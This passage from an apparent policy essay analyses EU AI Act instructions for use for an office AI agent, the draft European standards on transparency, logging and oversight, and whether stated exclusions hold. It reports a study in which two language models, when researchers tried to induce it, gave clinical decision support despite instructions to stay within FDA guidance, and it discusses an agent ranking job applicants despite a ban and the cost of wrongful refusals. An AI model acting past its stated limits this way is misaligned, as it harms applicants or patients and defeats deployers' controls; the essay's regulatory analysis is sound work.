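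The specimen is concise enough for Article 13(2), because an employee can read it in about a minute.

Correct instructions are harder to write than they seem, because statements that are true separately can contradict each other. If the access entry said "It can open only the mailboxes you release," it would be false for any employee logged in to webmail, since the agent could open the mailbox through the browser. The specimen therefore limits the claim to the email and file tools. The approval entry needs the same kind of limit for the same reason.

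Clarity depends partly on wording. Some readers would take "The agent may not refuse" to mean that the agent might go ahead, and others that it has no right to object. To check for such misreadings, the provider could give the specimen page to 20 office employees, describe ten jobs, and ask which ones the agent has been tested on, which are untested and which are forbidden. If six employees think that shortlisting applicants is untested when it is actually forbidden, the provider should rewrite the entry.

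Completeness is harder to achieve. The specimen omits a cybersecurity figure, an expected lifetime and computing needs, which are all among the minimum contents in Article 13(3). A second page could supply these.

The entry on other office tasks has a gap that a second page cannot fill, because the tasks have not been tested. For a high-risk system, the European Commission's text of the Article requires the instructions to include a level of accuracy against which the system "has been tested and validated". "Allowed but untested" is concise, correct and clear, but it does not meet that requirement. The provider of a high-risk agent could not lawfully use such an entry for tasks within the agent's intended purpose, and would have to test them or stop offering them.

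If the provider sold the agent without any limits, the instructions would have to cover some 25 uses in Annex III. At only 100 words per use, they would be 2,500 words long, ten times the length of the specimen, and the provider would first have to run the tests. It could reasonably give each user a short page with a separate sheet for each use, so that the instructions as a whole are complete and the part each reader needs is concise. Article 13(2) permits "an appropriate digital format", which makes this layout easy to provide, though no court has yet ruled on whether it meets that paragraph's requirements.

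An agent's instructions for use can therefore have all four qualities for the tasks its provider has tested. For other tasks, the provider can correctly state what it does not know, but that does not make the instructions complete.

### Do stated exclusions hold?

A provider's exclusion of sensitive uses can determine whether Article 13 applies, so it matters whether such exclusions work in practice. An exclusion can fail because the software carries out a prohibited task when asked, or because people ignore the ban.

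In the United States, a program that gives doctors certain kinds of advice on individual patients counts as a medical device and needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) tested whether two popular large language models could be induced to give such advice. No large language model was authorised for clinical decision support at the time. The two models "readily produced devicelike decision support across a range of scenarios", even though the researchers had instructed them to stay within the FDA's guidelines.

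The experiment shows that an instruction to a model is a weak barrier. It does not show how often ordinary users would get past one, because the researchers were trying to induce the forbidden output. Newer models may also follow such instructions better than the two Weissman and colleagues tested in 2024.

The reason they give for the difficulty, that a model's free text is hard to confine to what a regulator permits, applies to office agents too. The maker of a recruitment tool can stop it showing scores by removing the field that displays them. An office agent has no such field, so if an employee asks it to summarise 60 CVs and suggest whom to call first, it can rank the applicants in a single sentence.

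The specimen therefore warns that the agent might still do forbidden things. A provider that wants to make a stronger claim could test the agent with 200 differently worded requests for forbidden rankings, including indirect ones, and publish how many the agent refused. The provider should also publish how often the agent wrongly refused to rank suppliers or hotels, because a high rate would tempt customers to find ways around the block.

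*Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on patient information, reports that general-purpose models currently carry statements that people should not use them for clinical decisions, yet the public increasingly uses them for health decisions. The statements have not prevented that use. They may have reduced it, but nobody can observe what people would have done without them.

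Neither source is about employers. Unlike a patient, an employer can discipline an employee who breaks a rule and can remove the agent's access to CVs. A ban is likely to work better where the customer enforces it, so the provider should address it to the manager who sets the permissions as well as to the employee who types the request.

### Do deployers read and act on documentation?

People still use chatbots for health decisions, but that doesn't show whether they disregarded the warnings or never read them. The difference matters to the provider because an unread warning should appear in a better place, while only a technical limit will help if people read the warning and carry on.

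The practitioners interviewed for the 2022 paper on interactive model cards did read such documents, but they were specialists choosing a model. Their behavior is a poor basis for assuming that an employee with 60 CVs to get through, who mainly wants to finish, will consult the instructions before each job.

Article 13 requires information that is "accessible and comprehensible" to deployers, so a provider can comply by supplying a document that nobody opens. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions, which gives managers a reason to read them, but most of the staff who assign jobs to the agent will depend on what their managers pass on.

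A provider can test whether its warnings work. When customers' employees upload a file that looks like a CV, it could show half of them the forbidden uses and the other half only a link to the instructions. If 30 in every 1,000 uploads led to a ranking in the group shown the link, and 10 in every 1,000 did in the group shown the forbidden uses, the provider would know that the warning worked and roughly how well. It could then tell customers how well the warning worked under the conditions of the test.

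### Does honesty shift the risk to the deployer?

Suppose the firm reads that other office tasks are "allowed but untested" and has the agent draft a lease. The lease omits a clause letting the firm leave early, and nobody notices until the firm wants to move. The provider refers the firm to the warning that such tasks were untested.

A critic would say that honest instructions are there to give the provider a defence. The sentence cost the provider almost nothing, but the firm still could not judge the risk, because it had no test results, could not inspect the model and had nobody who knew how such agents fail at legal work. DuPont's letter about Teflon is an uncomfortable precedent, because it later helped DuPont in the lower court but did not keep the implants out of patients.

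A firm can act on the fact that nobody has checked the agent's leases without knowing how likely a bad one is, and silence from the provider would not have made it any better at judging that risk. The firm can give the job to a lawyer, have one review the draft, or limit the agent to leases on a standard form. Buyers can also use plain lists of tested tasks to compare products. They can see that one provider has tested two tasks and its competitor 20, which they could not learn from two claims of "enterprise-grade reliability". Only the provider knows what it has tested, so the firm cannot get this information elsewhere.

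The two sides mainly disagree about what to compare the warning with. The firm is better off with the warning than with silence, but worse off than if the provider had tested the agent on leases. Which comparison is fair depends on how easily the provider could have run those tests. If 1,000 customers each ran 300 tests on the same kind of task, they would run 300,000 tests to learn what the provider could learn from 300. "Untested" is therefore a poor excuse for a task that many customers assign, though a provider can reasonably say it of a task that a single customer assigns once.

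The AI Act draws a line of this kind only for high-risk systems, whose providers must test the uses they intend. For other agents, a provider can see from its own figures that thousands of customers draft leases, yet still leave the entry unchanged for years. A fair rule of thumb would be that providers should test or exclude any task that becomes common among their customers.

The argument that a deployer can refuse is also weaker when someone else bears the harm. A bad lease hurts the firm that accepted the risk, but a bad ranking mostly hurts applicants, who never saw the warning and had no chance to refuse. Admitting ignorance to the employer is not enough for such uses, and the specimen forbids them.

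### The draft European standards

Harmonised standards could turn some of these judgements into rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten subjects, including information for users and human oversight. The standards were to contain "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. Providers do not have to follow a harmonised standard, but once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a system that conforms to the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

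The Commission set a deadline of 31 August 2025, which the standards bodies missed. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official standards portal, still listed three relevant drafts as under development:

| Draft | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Went to public enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Under development in July 2026 |
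| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German public enquiry ended on 7 October 2026 |

The numbering can mislead readers of older commentary. In January, according to Nannini and colleagues, part 1 covered logging, transparency and oversight together, and part 2 covered accuracy and robustness.

The transparency draft matters most for instructions, but its published summary is very general. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists the draft's contents as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations that supply AI systems in any sector. A standard for every sector is unlikely to specify how to measure success at matching invoices, so the provider will probably still have to choose its own metrics.

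In the meantime, a provider could use an international standard to check that the headings in its instructions leave nothing out. iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), a sales page, describes the standard as a taxonomy that sorts information about AI systems by level and relates it to what different readers need. Following the standard does not prove compliance with the Act, and the Commission warns in its request against basing harmonised standards on international ones that don't fit the Act's purpose and approach.

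More is public about oversight. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the contents list that the German standards body DIN published with the draft, divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Other headings cover the time people have to react, cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, tests for automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine too readily), and functions to disregard, override or reverse an output. The draft also has a clause on instructions for use.

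Two of these headings are directly relevant to the office agent. Gardhouse and Oueslati warn that people may be unable to step in when an agent acts very fast, and the drafters have at least given that problem its own clause. Another clause covers measures that the provider leaves to the deployer and includes a subsection headed "Limitations on residual risk". If that subsection caps the risk that a provider may leave for its customers to manage, it would partly answer the critic of honest instructions. A provider of a high-risk agent then couldn't rely on the instruction "check every result" where the remaining danger was too great.

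The logging draft is the most detailed in public. A sample on iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* page defines traceability, in the context of Article 12, as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version sold and stayed within its intended purpose. A log of rankings would show that an invoice tool had departed from its purpose, but almost nothing in the log could show the same of an agent sold for "everyday office work".

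Two other details in the draft would affect the specimen. The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, so a log could record that an approval request never came. And if harm is irreversible, providers must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Six months might be long enough for a misdirected email, but an applicant who suspects discrimination may need the logs for longer.

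None of the three drafts is specifically about agents. Nannini and colleagues note that the draft standards, like the Act, do not use "agent" as a category, though they expect the standards to cover some of the problems agents cause. They also cite The Future Society, a policy institute, which concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Gardhouse and Oueslati, who work there, want the Commission to make sure the drafters address agents explicitly, starting with human oversight, data management and performance measurement.

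The timetable makes late additions difficult. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted a temporary shortcut that allows a draft that passes its public enquiry to be published without a formal vote. According to Nannini and colleagues, it covers six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it will start preparing immediately after publication. If the oversight draft takes this route, anyone who asked for a clause on agents during the enquiry will have to wait for the second edition.
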